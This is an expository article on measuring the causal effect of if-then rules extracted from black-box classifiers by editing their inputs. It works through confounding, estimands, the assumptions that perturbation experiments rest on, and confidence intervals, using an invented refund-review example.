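# Estimating the causal effects of extracted rules in black-box models by perturbing inputs

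## Rules, black-box models and causal effects

A machine-learning classifier takes an input, such as a product review or a loan application, and returns a label. Many classifiers are too complicated for people to see directly why they return a given label, so researchers summarise their behaviour in short if-then rules, such as "if the review mentions a refund, the model predicts 'negative'". These rules are easy to read but can mislead, because the model may be responding to something that usually accompanies the mention of a refund rather than to the mention itself. An investigator can test this by adding the mention to reviews or removing it, and observing how the labels change. The size of that change is the causal effect of the rule's condition on the model's output.

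### Black boxes and the rules extracted from them

A black-box model is one that an investigator can query with inputs but whose internals the investigator does not use. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) count a model as a black box if its internals are unknown, or if they are known but no human can interpret them. A neural network may therefore be a black box even to an engineer who has all its weights. Guidotti and colleagues also require the investigator to be able to query the model as often as necessary, which they think would be possible in a court case or when a company stress-tests its own product.

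A rule is a statement that if an input meets a condition, the model gives a certain output. In one example from Guidotti and colleagues' paper, the model denies a loan request if the applicant is 25 or younger, has no job and asks for more than 5,000. The condition is the "if" part, here three requirements joined by "and". The context is everything in the input that the condition doesn't refer to, such as whether the applicant owns a car. *DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) applies the same division to text, with rules such as "the best movie" → positive, where the condition is the presence of those three words and the context is the rest of the review.

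The oldest way to extract such rules is to train a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) draw new inputs from a distribution fitted to the training data, label them with the black box, and grow a decision tree that reproduces the labels. Each path from the root to a leaf is a rule. The tree's fidelity is its accuracy in predicting the black box's output on held-out inputs.

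Some methods extract rules through frequent-pattern mining, which starts by counting how often patterns occur. Zhang and colleagues collect word sequences that are common in the training data and keep those strongly associated with one predicted label, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means that the sequence and label always occur together. For tabular data, *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) first uses another explanation method to mark the features that matter for each prediction, then finds sets of features that are often marked together and builds rules on those sets.

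Local if-then explanations start from a single prediction. The best-known method, Anchors, makes many altered copies of an input and adds requirements to a rule one at a time until nearly all the copies that satisfy it keep the original label. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) gives the rule "best" → positive for the sentence "This is the best movie that I've ever seen". Anchors reports each rule's precision, the share of satisfying copies that keep the label, and its coverage, the share of all copies that satisfy the rule. In an example from *A Sea of Words* (2022), a four-word rule has a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12.

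Precision describes only the copies in which the four words are present, so a score like 0.97 doesn't measure how strongly the words affect the prediction. If 95% of the copies without them were positive too, the words would have very little effect. Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, criticize methods for interpreting black boxes, including rule extraction, for mostly picking up how a model's inputs correlate with its outputs. This criticism can also apply to methods that query the model on fresh inputs, as Bastani and colleagues do, because those inputs imitate the training data and features that occur together in the training data will tend to occur together in the imitation.

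### The refund example

The refund rule and all its figures come from an invented example. A sentiment classifier labels as negative 90% of reviews that mention a refund and 40% of the others. Because of this 0.50 gap, any of the methods above might return the rule "mentions a refund → negative".

Suppose an investigator now takes 200 reviews and prepares two versions of each, one that mentions a refund and one that doesn't. She deletes the mention from reviews that already have it and adds it to those that don't. An edit made to see how the output responds is called a perturbation. The two sets of reviews are the arms of the comparison, with the rule's condition true in the first and false in the second. The classifier labels 75% of the reviews in the first arm negative and 55% of those in the second, so the gap has shrunk to 0.20.

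The gaps differ because reviews that mention refunds also contain other angry words, and the classifier responds to those as well. One set of numbers that produces all four percentages looks like this, with half of the 200 reviews mentioning a refund to begin with:

| Rest of the review | Labelled negative with the mention | Labelled negative without it | Number among the 100 reviews that mention a refund | Number among the 100 others |
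|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 100% | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| Calm | 50% | 30% | 20 | 80 |

Before any editing, 90 of the 100 reviews that mention a refund are labeled negative (80 angry and 10 calm), compared with 40 of the 100 that don't (16 angry and 24 calm). After the editing, each arm contains all 200 reviews, 100 angry and 100 calm. The model labels 150 of them negative with the mention (75%) and 110 without it (55%). In this table, the mention adds 20 points for both angry and calm reviews. The other 30 points of the original 50-point gap come from the angry words, which raise the negative share by 50 points and are 60 points more common in reviews that mention a refund.

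This is confounding, where a common cause makes the condition and the output vary together, so a simple comparison mixes the condition's effect with the effect of something else. Here the common cause is a bad purchase, which leads customers to ask for their money back and also to write angrily. The angry wording then affects the classifier's output.

Confounding can produce a large difference in a model's output between inputs that satisfy a rule's condition and inputs that don't, even when the condition has no effect on the output. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes a model that looks only at an animal's colour, in a dataset where 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. A rule that predicts the model's output from "the animal is a cat" would be right 90% of the time, but changing a white cat into a white dog would not change the output.

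### Observing and setting

The investigator's change to the reviews was an intervention. She set the condition to hold or fail, whatever the review had said before, and left the context alone. The notation for this comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(negative | mention) is the probability of a negative label among reviews that happen to mention a refund, which is 0.90 in the example. P(negative | do(mention)) is the probability of a negative label when someone makes the reviews mention a refund, which is 0.75.

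The two quantities average over different contexts. Writing c for a context, and adding up over all of them:

P(negative | mention) = Σ P(negative | mention, c) × P(c | mention)

P(negative | do(mention)) = Σ P(negative | mention, c) × P(c)

The two expressions differ only in the last factor. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the same pair, for numerical features, to show how a method can credit a feature that the model ignores. In the example, the model has two yes/no inputs and returns the first, but the two inputs always agree in the data. The average output therefore follows the second input perfectly if we condition on it, but stays at one half if we set it by hand and let the first input vary as it usually does.

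The example also shows a limit of fidelity, since a surrogate tree that splits on the second input would match this model on every case in the data but be wrong about what the model uses. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes such empirical fidelity from functional equivalence, which means agreement on every input in the domain. A functionally equivalent tree would also match the model on edited inputs, provided that the domain includes them, but a tree that is only faithful to the data is not guaranteed to.

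The average causal effect is the mean change in output when the condition is made to hold rather than fail:

P(negative | do(mention)) − P(negative | do(no mention)) = 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.20

Another 200 reviews would give a slightly different figure. More importantly, the average effect can change greatly with the context distribution, meaning the probabilities with which contexts are drawn. Suppose that mentioning a refund had no effect on angry reviews, which the classifier already labelled negative, and raised the share of calm reviews labelled negative by 40 percentage points. The average effect would still be 0.20 over all 200 reviews, half of which are calm, but it would be 0.08 over the reviews that originally mentioned a refund and 0.32 over the others. All three figures are correct, but quoting any of them without its context distribution would be a mistake.

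Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, arrange such questions on what they call Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung covers whether A correlates with B, the next whether changing A changes B, and the highest whether changing A would have changed B for this particular input. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify claims on the next. They write mainly about research on the internals of language models, but the warning also applies to extracted rules. The gap of 0.50 is evidence about the lowest rung, and people read the rule as a claim about a higher one.

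### Causes for the model and causes in the world

An effect on a model's output is a fact about the model. Janzing and colleagues regard the inputs of an algorithm as causes of its output, but add that this does not establish how the features are related outside the computer. They use separate symbols for an object's true features and the values entered into the algorithm, since an investigator can change the entered values without changing the true features. For example, adding a mention of a refund to a review changes the model's input, but not whether the customer received a refund.

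A rule can identify a cause of a model's output without being a sensible reason for it. Zhang and colleagues imagine training data in which every book review is positive and every film review is negative. A model trained on this data might label "this book is badly written" positive because of the words "this book". Those words don't justify the label, but if the model responds to them, the rule is a true causal statement about the model. The rule is also useful because it exposes a fault that accuracy on similar data would hide.

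Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree from a random forest (a model that pools many decision trees) trained to predict the risk of diabetes. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree assigned low risk to those with any of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician told the researchers that these diagnoses have no known connection with diabetes. The physician guessed that patients who had them were more likely to have seen a doctor in the past year, and that the doctor may have recommended steps to lower their risk. The pattern was real in both the data and the forest's predictions. Adding and deleting the diagnosis in patients' records could show whether the nail infection itself affects the forest's predictions, but no number of queries to the forest can show whether nail infections protect anyone from diabetes.

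Some of the disagreement in the literature comes from confusing what drives a model's output with what causes the real outcome. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) examine when the change in prediction that follows a change in one feature reveals a direct cause of the real outcome. They call this change "inherently association", and they are right that further conditions must hold before it reveals such a cause. Those conditions don't matter when the question is what drives the model's output, so their claim doesn't contradict Janzing and colleagues, although it appears to.

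### Why querying resembles an experiment

A patient either has an operation or doesn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. Khademi and Honavar describe this standard problem and define the average causal effect as the difference between the mean outcomes under the two treatments. A randomised trial gets round the problem by assigning patients at random, which makes the two groups alike on average.

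With a model, the investigator can improve on this by submitting the same review twice, once with the mention and once without. The two arms then have exactly the same contexts, so she doesn't have to rely on chance to balance them. *CAFÉ* (2025) tests black-box models with such pairs, creating two altered inputs from each test case. The direction of causation is also clear, since, as *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) observes, the inputs cause the outputs in each individual case and not the other way round. Khademi and Honavar instead treat a model's inputs and outputs as observational data and reweight them to remove confounding, which requires them to assume that no unobserved confounder remains. An investigator who can edit the inputs directly doesn't need that assumption in the same way, though she has to make others about her edits.

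Making the right edits is the hard part, especially in text. Changing "smoker" from yes to no in a table means changing one cell, but a text can mention a refund in many ways. "I demanded a refund" and "they refunded me within the hour" both meet the condition, yet they could easily push a sentiment classifier in opposite directions. The first also adds a tone of complaint, so if the label changes, the cause may be "demanded" rather than "refund". Deleting a mention can also leave the next sentence referring to something no longer in the text.

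Swapping contexts can create implausible inputs. To test whether "this book" drives a positive label, Zhang and colleagues attach the phrase to contexts that the model scores as neutral. One of their examples is "was played in the cinema". The model will label the resulting sentence, as it will any string of words, but it is less clear how much we can learn from that label about how the model treats ordinary book reviews.

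## What perturbation must satisfy to identify a rule's effect

The refund experiment gave an effect of 0.20, but that figure depends on the wording of the mention as well as the context distribution. The investigator must therefore specify the quantity she wants, which statisticians call the estimand, before she edits anything. Joshi and colleagues define an estimand as a quantity that would answer the question of interest if someone could compute it exactly, and an estimator as a procedure that approximates it from data. An estimand is identifiable if the available evidence rules out every value but one. The original gap of 0.50 doesn't identify the effect of mentioning a refund because it is confounded.

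### The effect as a formula

An input consists of s, the part the rule refers to, and c, the context. In a table of loan applicants, s might be an applicant's employment cell and c the rest of the row. In a review, s is the wording of the refund mention, or its absence, and c is the rest of the text. Let f(s, c) be 1 if the model labels the input negative and 0 if it doesn't. If the model's answers vary at random, f(s, c) is instead the probability of a negative label.

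The effect depends on three distributions. Q is the context distribution. G1 contains the ways of meeting the rule's condition, each with its probability, and G0 contains the ways of breaking it. The average causal effect is then:

Effect(Q, G1, G0) = mean over c from Q of [ mean of f(s, c) with s from G1 − mean of f(s, c) with s from G0 ]

To see why G1 matters, suppose the model labels 85% of the 200 reviews negative when they contain "I demanded a refund", 45% when they contain "they refunded me within the hour", and 55% when they mention no refund. Relative to no mention, the first phrase has an effect of +0.30 and the second an effect of −0.10. If an investigator uses the first phrase in three quarters of her edits and the second in the rest, the model labels 75% of the edited reviews negative, and she estimates an effect of 0.20, as in the original experiment. If she uses the two phrases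 equally often, she estimates 0.10.

The choice of G0 can change the result just as much. If she replaces the mention with "I asked for an exchange" instead of deleting it, and the model labels 65% of those reviews negative, the effect falls from 0.20 to 0.10. She is now comparing reviews that mention a refund with reviews that mention an exchange, rather than with reviews that had the mention deleted.

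Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, define a very similar quantity for the effect of texts on readers. They split a text into focal language, such as humour, and non-focal language, which is everything else. Their "isolated" effect averages over the same distribution of non-focal language in both arms. They contrast it with the "natural" effect, where non-focal language keeps the distribution it has in each group of texts. In the refund example, 0.50 is a natural effect and 0.20 is an isolated one.

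Lin and colleagues suggest two practical choices of Q: all the texts in a collection, or only those that already have the focal attribute. In the variant of the refund example where the mention affects only calm reviews, the first choice gives 0.20 and the second gives 0.08. But the attribute in their formula is either present or absent, so the formula has no G1 or G0 and no obvious way to represent the difference between "demanded" and "within the hour".

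Researchers can't settle which of these figures is right by estimating them more carefully. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) makes the same point about measuring how much one training example contributed to a model's behaviour. Researchers might give the example more weight or change its training objective, and then retrain the model or only update it locally. These choices can produce different rankings of the examples even when they compute every influence exactly.

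### Five assumptions

To estimate the effect, the investigator draws a context from Q, a way of meeting the condition from G1 and a way of breaking it from G0. She runs the model on both versions and subtracts one output from the other. If five assumptions hold, the mean of these differences over many draws approaches the effect in the formula.

Both arms must share the same contexts. Using each review in both arms guarantees this, unless the investigator then discards edits from one arm. Suppose a refund mention sounds absurd in 40 of the calm reviews, and she drops those 40 from the refund arm only. That arm now has 100 angry reviews and 60 calm ones, and the model labels 130 of the 160 negative, or 81%. The other arm still gives 55%, so the effect appears to be 0.26. Dropping both versions of a review keeps the arms matched but generally changes Q. If she had dropped both versions of those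 40 reviews, she would still have found 0.20, but only because the mention has the same effect on angry and calm reviews here.

Asking a language model to write new reviews with and without a mention of a refund would also break this assumption, because the reviews that mention refunds would probably be angrier. Drawing the contexts independently of the mention, as Janzing and colleagues do with their numerical features, avoids this problem. Lin and colleagues work with existing texts, so they reweight them to make the two groups comparable. Reweighting requires overlap, which means every kind of context must have some chance of occurring both with and without the attribute. Writing both versions of each review removes the need for overlap in the data, but it may produce reviews that no customer would write.

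The edit must change only s. If adding the mention also changes the context from c to c′, the difference between the two outputs splits into two parts:

f(s₁, c′) − f(s₀, c) = [f(s₁, c) − f(s₀, c)] + [f(s₁, c′) − f(s₁, c)]

The first bracket is the effect the investigator wants to estimate, and the second is the effect of an off-target change. If the added sentence also makes the review sound angrier, and the anger adds another 8 points, she will report 0.28. More queries would make her more confident in this estimate without correcting the error.

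Holding the context fixed also excludes from the measured effect any influence that a feature has through other inputs. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) discusses redlining, in which housing lenders left race out of their decisions but used zip codes, which are strongly linked to race in a segregated city. An investigator who changed only the race field in loan applications would find no effect. She would be right to conclude that the model doesn't use that field, but wrong to conclude that race has no influence on its decisions.

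Adler and colleagues capture this indirect influence by altering the other features just enough that the removed feature can no longer be predicted from them, then recording how far the model's accuracy falls. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) similarly distinguishes between asking why a model predicted lung cancer and asking what caused that prediction. The causes would include factors that affect the model only through other features.

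The investigator must also specify the ways of meeting and breaking the condition, along with the proportion of each, and make her edits in those proportions. If she tells assistants to "add a refund mention" and lets them choose the words, she gets the effect of whatever mixture they write. One team might find an effect of 0.30 and another −0.10, and they could not explain the disagreement unless they had kept their wordings. She may let the wording depend on the context, for example by putting "demanded" only in angry reviews. The arms would still share their contexts, but she would need to report this choice as part of G1.

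Q must be the population the question is about. An effect measured on film reviews may not hold for toaster reviews, and an effect measured on scrambled text may not hold for any real review. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) defends methods that replace features with random background values against the complaint that they produce unrealistic inputs. It argues that these methods, by definition, target the model's behaviour under such replacements, so odd behaviour on unrealistic inputs isn't an approximation error. This is true, but measuring that behaviour exactly still doesn't answer a question about realistic inputs.

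Finally, the model must not change between queries. Suppose the investigator submits the refund arm on Monday and the other arm on Tuesday, and overnight the provider installs an update that raises the share of negative labels by 5 points. She will measure an effect of 0.15 instead of 0.20. A chatbot that keeps earlier messages in its context can cause a similar error, because its answer to one version of a review may depend on the other version. She can guard against this by submitting each input in a fresh session. To guard against updates, she can submit inputs from both arms in random order. An update would then affect both arms about equally, although her estimate would be an average over two models.

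### A rule with a superfluous condition

Many extracted rules have conditions with several parts, which an investigator can break in several ways. Suppose that a model returns 1 whenever A is true and ignores everything else, but B often accompanies A, and an extraction method returns the rule "A and B → 1". The only way to meet this condition is to make A and B both true. There are three ways to break it:

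| How the edit breaks "A and B" | Mean output after the edit | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A false, B true | 0 | 1 |
| A true, B false | 1 | 0 |
| Both false | 0 | 1 |
| Each of the three, equally often | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Every figure in the last column is correct for its own G0. But if the investigator reports only that "A and B" has an effect of 2/3, readers will naturally think B contributes to it.

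Sampling inputs that break the rule from real data doesn't solve the problem. If A and B are independent, with A true in 90% of the data and B in 10%, A is still true in 81 of every 91 inputs that break the rule, and the effect is 0.11. Swapping the percentages raises the effect to 0.99, even though the model and the rule stay the same.

If a rule consists of A and k irrelevant conditions, and all the ways of breaking it are equally likely, its effect is 2^k / (2^(k+1) − 1). This is 2/3 for one irrelevant condition and 4/7 for two, and it stays above one half however many there are. A rule with one useful condition and ten irrelevant ones could therefore still appear to have a substantial effect.

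An investigator can avoid this problem by testing each part separately, breaking it while the others stay true. In this example, breaking A has an effect of 1 and breaking B has an effect of 0, so she can drop B. But a part can also have an effect of 0 because another part is enough to produce the same output. If the model returned 1 whenever A or B was true, breaking either one alone would change nothing, but breaking both would change the output. She can distinguish the two models by testing B again with A false, because B would still have no effect in the model that uses only A but would determine the output in the model that uses either.

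In practice, too, changing a single feature often fails to alter a prediction. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, trained a classifier on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, replacing any single feature had no influence on the prediction. They explain this with the example of a classifier that selects only people who are old and have a high income. For a young person with a low income, changing either feature alone has no effect, but changing both does. They therefore also measure the influence of sets of features, and a feature's marginal influence, which is how much adding it to a set increases the set's influence. A superfluous condition's marginal influence is zero for every set.

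*Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations* (Li, Tran and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler check, which counts a combination as an interaction only if its average effect is larger than that of its strongest component. "A and B" fails this check because its average effect is 2/3 and that of A alone is 1. But the check wouldn't catch every superfluous part. If the model requires both A and B, the rule is "A and B and C", and all eight combinations are equally common, the rule scores 6/7 while A and B score only 1/2 each, so the rule passes even though C is superfluous. Rules like this are why Li and colleagues' algorithm needs its further step, which removes redundant combinations.

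### How earlier definitions fill in the formula

Researchers have defined an input's causal influence in several ways, which amount to different choices of Q, G1 and G0. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay et al., 2019) measures the average causal effect of an input neuron, which is one of a neural network's input values. It sets the neuron to a chosen value, averages the output over the other inputs, and subtracts a baseline. The baseline is the average output when the neuron's value is drawn uniformly from its range, so G0 includes the chosen value. If the network just returned a yes/no input, this baseline would give the value 1 an effect of one half, compared with 1 under the usual definition. The paper does use 0 as the baseline for yes/no inputs in one of its experiments.

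Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that the inputs don't cause one another, although hidden factors may affect several inputs at once. Setting one input then leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, so Q is their distribution in the data. Editing one cell of a table meets this assumption automatically because the other cells don't change. The assumption fails when a network's output at one step becomes its input at the next, as in a network they trained to predict the path of an aircraft. In that case, they set the value and rerun the network on each training sequence so that later inputs can change too. The measured effect then includes influence that passes through those later inputs, so the context is no longer held fixed.

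In one of their simulations, only the first three numbers in each sequence determined its correct label, but their method gave the third number an effect of zero. To check this, they replaced each number in turn with random noise. Out of a million predictions, 1,956 changed when they replaced the first number, 9 when they replaced the second and none when they replaced the third. The network had learned to classify sequences with 98.94% accuracy without using the third number.

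Datta and colleagues replace one feature of the inputs with a random draw from its distribution in the data, then compare the classifier's decisions before and after. Their example is a moving company whose classifier approves 20% of the women who apply. Randomising the applicants' gender leaves this figure unchanged, but randomising their weight-lifting ability raises the hiring of women by 20%. The analyst concludes that the classifier responds to lifting ability rather than gender, even though gender is correlated with its decisions.

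Because one arm is the unedited data, the result can depend heavily on which inputs the analyst examines. In the refund example, suppose mentions are redrawn at random so that each review has an even chance of containing one. Among the reviews that originally mentioned a refund, the share labelled negative falls from 90% to 80%, an influence of 0.10. Over all 200 reviews, the share is 65% both before and after, so the influence is zero, even though a mention adds 20 points to the share for angry and calm reviews alike. The zero correctly describes how the overall share responds when refund mentions are shuffled among reviews, but it is a badly misleading estimate of a mention's effect.

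Datta and colleagues let the analyst choose the outcome to examine and the distribution of replacements. For example, to explain why two people received different decisions, she would replace the first person's features with the second's. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits their framework with separating the question about influence from the method of estimating it, and adds that an attribution score is meaningful only once the analyst has specified the perturbation.

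Of these definitions, Li and colleagues' explanatory causal effect is the closest to the refund experiment. It is the change in the probability of an output when a yes/no feature goes from 0 to 1 and every other input stays fixed. G1 and G0 then contain one value each, and the average version weights contexts by how often they occur in the data. But Li and colleagues estimate the effect from a dataset of inputs and predictions, without submitting new inputs to the model. Like Khademi and Honavar, they must therefore assume that no confounder is missing from the data. They also need cases with both values of the feature in the same context. Janzing and colleagues' example, in which two features always agree, has no such cases, but an investigator who could query the model would need to submit only two inputs and compare the outputs.

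### Necessity and sufficiency

A rule with a small average effect isn't necessarily unreliable, because the size of the effect doesn't measure sufficiency. A condition is sufficient for an output if making it hold produces the output, and necessary if making it fail removes the output. If a model labels a review negative whenever it contains "refund" or "broken", adding "refund" always results in a negative label, so the word is sufficient in every context. But if 90% of the contexts already contain "broken", the average effect of adding "refund" is only 0.10, because those contexts would be labeled negative anyway.

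*Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) builds on Judea Pearl's definitions of necessity and sufficiency. The probability of necessity is the chance that, in cases where the cause and the outcome both occurred, the outcome would not have occurred without the cause. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that, in cases where neither occurred, the cause would have produced the outcome. The probability that the cause is both necessary and sufficient is the sum of these two probabilities, each weighted by the share of cases it applies to.

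We can calculate all three from the refund table if we assume that adding a mention never removes a negative label. Of the 90 reviews that mention a refund and receive a negative label, 20 lose the label when the investigator deletes the mention, so the probability of necessity is 20/90, or 0.22. Of the 60 reviews with neither a mention nor a negative label, 20 become negative when she adds a mention, so the probability of sufficiency is 20/60, or 0.33. The weighted sum is 0.22 × 0.45 + 0.33 × 0.30, which is 0.20.

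The probability of necessity and sufficiency equals the average effect here only because adding the mention never removes a negative label. If it made 30% of reviews negative and removed the negative label from another 10%, the average effect would still be 0.20, but the probability of necessity and sufficiency would be 0.30. The investigator has both versions of every review, so she can count the changes in each direction, at least if the model is deterministic.

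Chen and colleagues' method, FANS, applies these probabilities to perturbations. The cause is a perturbation of some chosen features, and the outcome is a change in the prediction. To estimate sufficiency, FANS selects inputs similar to the one under study whose predictions did not change when the other features were perturbed. It then perturbs the chosen features in those inputs and records how often the prediction changes. To estimate necessity, it starts with inputs whose predictions did change when the chosen features were perturbed, then perturbs the other features instead and records how often the prediction stays the same.

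Chen and colleagues motivate FANS with a model that has three features and returns 1 only if X₁ − X₂ is greater than 1. At the input (1, 1, 1), replacing any of the features with zero leaves the output at 0, so an ordinary perturbation test can score X₁ and X₃ the same, even though X₃ never affects the output. FANS can distinguish them because it also examines similar inputs, and perturbing X₁ may change the output for some of those.

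A FANS score shouldn't be read as an average causal effect, because the method selects its inputs partly by how the model responded to them. That suits a question about necessity, but it means the investigator hasn't chosen Q. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) also takes the original prediction into account when it adapts the probability of sufficiency to human-readable concepts. To represent not perturbing the chosen features, Chen and colleagues perturb all the others, which is not the same as leaving the input alone.

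They also tested what each half of FANS contributes by removing one at a time on two graph datasets. Without the sufficiency half, the selected features often weren't enough to preserve the prediction. Without the necessity half, the selected features still preserved the prediction, but removing them changed it less reliably, and the selections were larger. Chen and colleagues attributed this to redundant features. The rule "A and B" has the same fault. Making both parts true always produces the output, so testing only for sufficiency would never reveal that B is superfluous.

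## The binomial estimator and its alternatives

Even if all five assumptions hold, the investigator sees the model's answers to only 200 reviews. She found an effect of 0.20, but with a different 200 she might have found 0.16 or 0.25. She therefore needs to know how far her estimate is likely to be from the average effect over the context distribution Q.

### From counts to an effect

The simplest method treats each query as a yes/no trial, like the toss of a biased coin. Let p be the probability that the model labels a newly drawn input in one arm negative. If the model labels k of the n inputs in that arm negative, the binomial estimator of p is the share k/n. A single query counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). The variance of the sum of n independent queries is n times as large, and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n². This gives:

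Variance of k/n = p(1 − p)/n

The standard error is the square root of this variance, calculated with the observed share in place of the unknown p. The estimated effect of the rule is the difference between the shares in the two arms.

"Binomial estimator" isn't a standard name for this procedure in work on extracted rules. *Discovering Reliable Causal Rules* (Budhathoki, Boley and Vreeken, 2020) describes the closest method, which treats the number of cases with a given outcome, among those that satisfy a rule, as a binomial variable. But its estimator compares the share of cases with that outcome when the rule is satisfied and when it isn't, then subtracts a penalty from the difference. It was also designed for existing data rather than perturbed inputs.

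If the model always gives the same label to the same review, the only source of chance is the choice of reviews. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, likewise treats the questions in a language model test as a sample from a larger, unseen population. If the investigator cared only about these 200 reviews, her estimate of 0.20 would have no sampling error. She needs a standard error because she wants to generalize to reviews she hasn't tried.

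Suppose first that she had used 400 reviews and assigned each at random to one arm. Li (2024) credits the statistician Jerzy Neyman with showing that random assignment is enough to make the difference in means unbiased and to justify a standard error for it. With 150 of 200 reviews negative in one arm and 110 of 200 in the other:

Standard error = √(0.75 × 0.25/200 + 0.55 × 0.45/200) = 0.047

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 0.11 to 0.29.

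In fact, she used the same 200 reviews in both arms, so she can calculate a difference for each review. The difference is 1 if the mention makes the label negative, −1 if it removes a negative label, and 0 if the label stays the same. Suppose 45 labels become negative and 5 stop being negative. The mean difference is still 40/200, or 0.20. The mean of the squared differences is 50/200, or 0.25, so the variance is 0.25 − 0.20² = 0.21. The standard error is then √(0.21/200) = 0.032, and the interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.26.

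Pairing helps because a furious review tends to be labeled negative in both arms, so subtracting one label from the other removes this shared variation. Without pairing, she would need about 414 reviews in each arm to get the same standard error.

The 150 reviews whose labels didn't change provide no evidence about the direction of the effect. If the mention had no average effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as lopsided as 45 to 5 would occur about four times in a billion. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, which remains valid even when few labels change.

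She can use the same formulas to calculate how many reviews to collect. If she expects a variance of about 0.21 and wants an interval of plus or minus 0.05, she needs 0.21 × (1.96/0.05)², or 323 reviews.

### Small samples and extreme shares

The usual interval assumes that the share k/n is roughly normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when n is small or the share is close to 0 or 1. If the model labels 20 of 20 reviews negative, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such intervals on simulated benchmark results for models whose true accuracy could be anything between 0 and 1. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

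The Wilson interval keeps a nonzero width even when all labels agree, because it calculates the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from the observed share k/n. It contains every p for which k/n lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. For 20 negative labels out of 20, it runs from 0.84 to 1. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It excludes a value of p if that value gives a probability below 2.5% to counts at least as high as the observed one, or to counts at least as low. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 0.83 to 1.

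Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true value at least 95% of the time whatever p is, but they are usually wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend Wilson intervals, or Bayesian intervals that start by treating every value of p as equally likely. The investigator might prefer Clopper-Pearson if she must guarantee a minimum level of confidence, for example when certifying that a rule holds in at least 95% of contexts. For 150 out of 200, the choice hardly matters, since the Wilson interval is 0.69 to 0.80 and the normal interval is 0.69 to 0.81.

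These intervals apply to a single arm. For the difference between two independent arms, Newcombe's method combines their Wilson intervals. Suppose the model labels 20 of 20 reviews negative in one arm and 16 of 20 in the other, which again gives an effect of 0.20. The normal interval runs from 0.02 to 0.38 and appears to rule out zero. Newcombe's interval runs from just below zero to 0.42, so the investigator shouldn't claim to have found an effect.

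### Paraphrases and repeated queries

An investigator with only 20 reviews might write ten paraphrases of each and query the model 200 times. The binomial formula would treat these as 200 independent trials, but the model will tend to give the same label to paraphrases of the same review. If each context (here, a review) has m paraphrases and the correlation between the labels of any two is ρ, the variance of the share is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the binomial variance. With ten paraphrases and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 5.5, so the 200 queries are equivalent to about 36 independent ones. The table shows how this equivalent number depends on the number of contexts, with the total number of queries fixed at 200 and the correlation at 0.5.

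| Contexts | Paraphrases of each | Equivalent number of independent queries |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 |
| 100 | 2 | 133 |
| 40 | 5 | 67 |
| 20 | 10 | 36 |
| 10 | 20 | 19 |

Even an unlimited number of paraphrases of 20 reviews would give only as much information as 40 independent queries, so she should use her queries on new reviews if she can get them. When both arms use the same contexts, each paraphrase gives a difference between its label with the mention and its label without it. The relevant correlation is then between these differences, and it may well be lower than the correlation between the labels.

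Benchmarks that ask several questions about one passage of text have the same problem. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* recommends standard errors that account for these clusters, and reports that on popular benchmarks they can be over three times as large as the naive ones. If the standard error is three times as large, the data give only as much precision as a ninth as many independent questions would.

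A clustered standard error adds a term to the binomial variance for every pair of queries that share a context. The term is positive when both labels deviate from the average in the same direction. Clustered standard errors work well with many contexts, but Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals also missed their stated coverage in small samples.

Another remedy is a beta-binomial model, which gives each context its own probability of a negative label, drawn from a beta distribution. Bowyer and colleagues use this model in their simulations of clustered questions. If the beta distribution has mean p and concentration d, the correlation within a context is 1/(d + 1). A correlation of 0.5 therefore means d = 1, where most contexts have a probability close to 0 or 1 and nearly all the paraphrases of a review get the same label.

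The cluster bootstrap makes no assumption about the shape of this distribution. The investigator draws 20 reviews at random from her 20, with replacement, keeps all the paraphrases of each in both arms, and recalculates the effect. She repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as her interval. But 20 reviews is a small sample for this method too, and resampling adds no information about reviews outside the sample.

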